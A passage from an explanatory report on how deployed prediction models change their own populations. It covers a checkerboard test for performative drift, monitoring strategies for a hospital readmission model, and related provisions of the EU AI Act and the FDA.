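A model can also change which cases it receives. For example, people who get a loan may encourage similar people to apply. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call this performative drift and propose a test for it, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection.

The test divides the range of one input into segments. For a fixed number of cases, called a trial, it predicts 1 for everyone in one segment and 0 for everyone in the next, regardless of their true class. In the following trial, it swaps the predictions. On a chart with the input on one axis and time on the other, the forced predictions look like a checkerboard.

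Once all the trials are finished, the method compares the first and last cases in each trial. Suppose the share of correct predictions for one class rises from 50% at the start of a trial to 60% at the end. Cases that match their forced prediction have become more common, as one would expect if the predictions attracted them. The method records +10 points in a list for correct predictions and −10 in a list for incorrect ones.

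Finally, a Mann–Whitney U test checks whether the values in one list tend to be higher than those in the other. If the difference is significant, the method reports that the predictions are changing the population. It does this separately for each class.

By default, the researchers used 100,000 cases in trials of 1,000, compared the first and last 100 cases of each trial, and set the significance level at 1%. The input ranged from −1 to 1 and had two segments.

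Swapping the predictions helps rule out exogenous change. If an outside trend brings in more cases from one segment, it raises the share of correct predictions in one trial and lowers it in the next, so its effects tend to cancel out. In simulations, the method worked well under gradual change and occasional sudden changes, but it detected far less when sudden changes came more often than the swaps. It can also raise a false alarm if a group of cases moves from one segment to another during a trial.

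When the simulated predictions had no influence, the method still reported an influence in 0–20% of runs. A test at the 1% level should do so in about 1%. The difference matters if most models have little influence. For example, if a quarter of the systems an organisation tests change their populations, and the method detects 95% of those but has a false-detection rate of 20%, only 61% of its detections would be correct.

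In simulations where predictions made similar cases rarer, the method detected the two strongest effects at least 94% of the time, a weaker one 50% of the time and the weakest 4% of the time. The 4% rate was no higher than the rate at which the method reported an effect when there was none.

The test works poorly alongside a model already in use. When a simple classifier handled a quarter of the cases, detection fell from 100% to 58%, and when it handled half, detection fell to 4%. The classifier soon brought the population to a steady state, leaving no further change to detect. An organisation would therefore have to run the test before or soon after launch.

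All the evidence comes from simulations. Gower-Winter and colleagues generated some datasets from scratch and added artificial feedback to three real ones. They found no real dataset with a known effect of this kind to test the method on. The method worked well on data about drinking water and loans, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed on credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were positive. They also acknowledge that the method requires deliberately misclassifying people, which is worse for those people than being in a holdout group, whose members only go without a prediction.

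### Monitoring a model while people act on it

Experiments can also be part of routine monitoring. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng and colleagues compare ways to detect when a hospital readmission model has become unreliable. Doctors see each patient's predicted risk and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment within five days. Because the appointments prevent some readmissions, the recorded outcomes do not show how well the model predicts.

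The researchers consider three things a hospital could monitor: precision and negative predictive value across all patients, the same measures within subgroups, and whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any subgroup. For each, the hospital can use ordinary records or randomise follow-up appointments with known probabilities. The researchers compare the resulting six procedures with a naive one that uses the recorded outcomes without adjustment.

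The procedures for the first two criteria weight patients as in the earlier medical testing example, here based on each patient's chances of getting a follow-up or going without one. The hospital knows these chances if it randomises appointments. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from ordinary records and assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. All the procedures then add up the shortfalls in performance over time and raise an alarm when the total passes a limit.

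In the simulations, the relation between patients' characteristics and readmission changed abruptly after 500 patients. The naive procedure was the fastest to detect the change when it affected all patients, partly because the follow-ups had lowered the recorded precision before anything was wrong with the model. In other settings, it was among the slowest.

Among the procedures that corrected for follow-ups, those that tested for overly extreme predictions were consistently the best at detecting the change. They are also the strictest, so they may raise an alarm over a problem in only a small subgroup, or over a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

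Randomising the appointments sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with a follow-up, because few patients had one in ordinary practice and randomisation gave one to more of them. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes without a follow-up, because it left fewer relevant cases. For the criterion on extreme predictions, randomised data and ordinary records gave similar results, so Feng and colleagues consider ordinary records a reasonable choice for that criterion in this example. A hospital that doubts whether its records contain the reasons for its doctors' decisions would have more reason to randomise.

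### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. Read literally, this does not cover a fixed model whose alerts lead doctors to act in ways that change the model's population.

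Article 72 is broader and requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and, where relevant, to examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. It does not require a holdout group or any other experiment, so the provider in the earlier example could report that precision had fallen from 40% to 15% without finding out that the alerts caused most of the drop.

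These duties are not yet in force for most systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in actual use. It asked which metrics and data sources evaluators use, how they detect changes in performance, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its results. The request sought evidence about existing practice and imposed no new duties.

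Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that if rules allow developers to update a model without new approval, the bias from retraining on altered outcomes could go unnoticed. They recommend deciding how to update a model before deploying it, when a hospital can still set up a holdout group from the first day.
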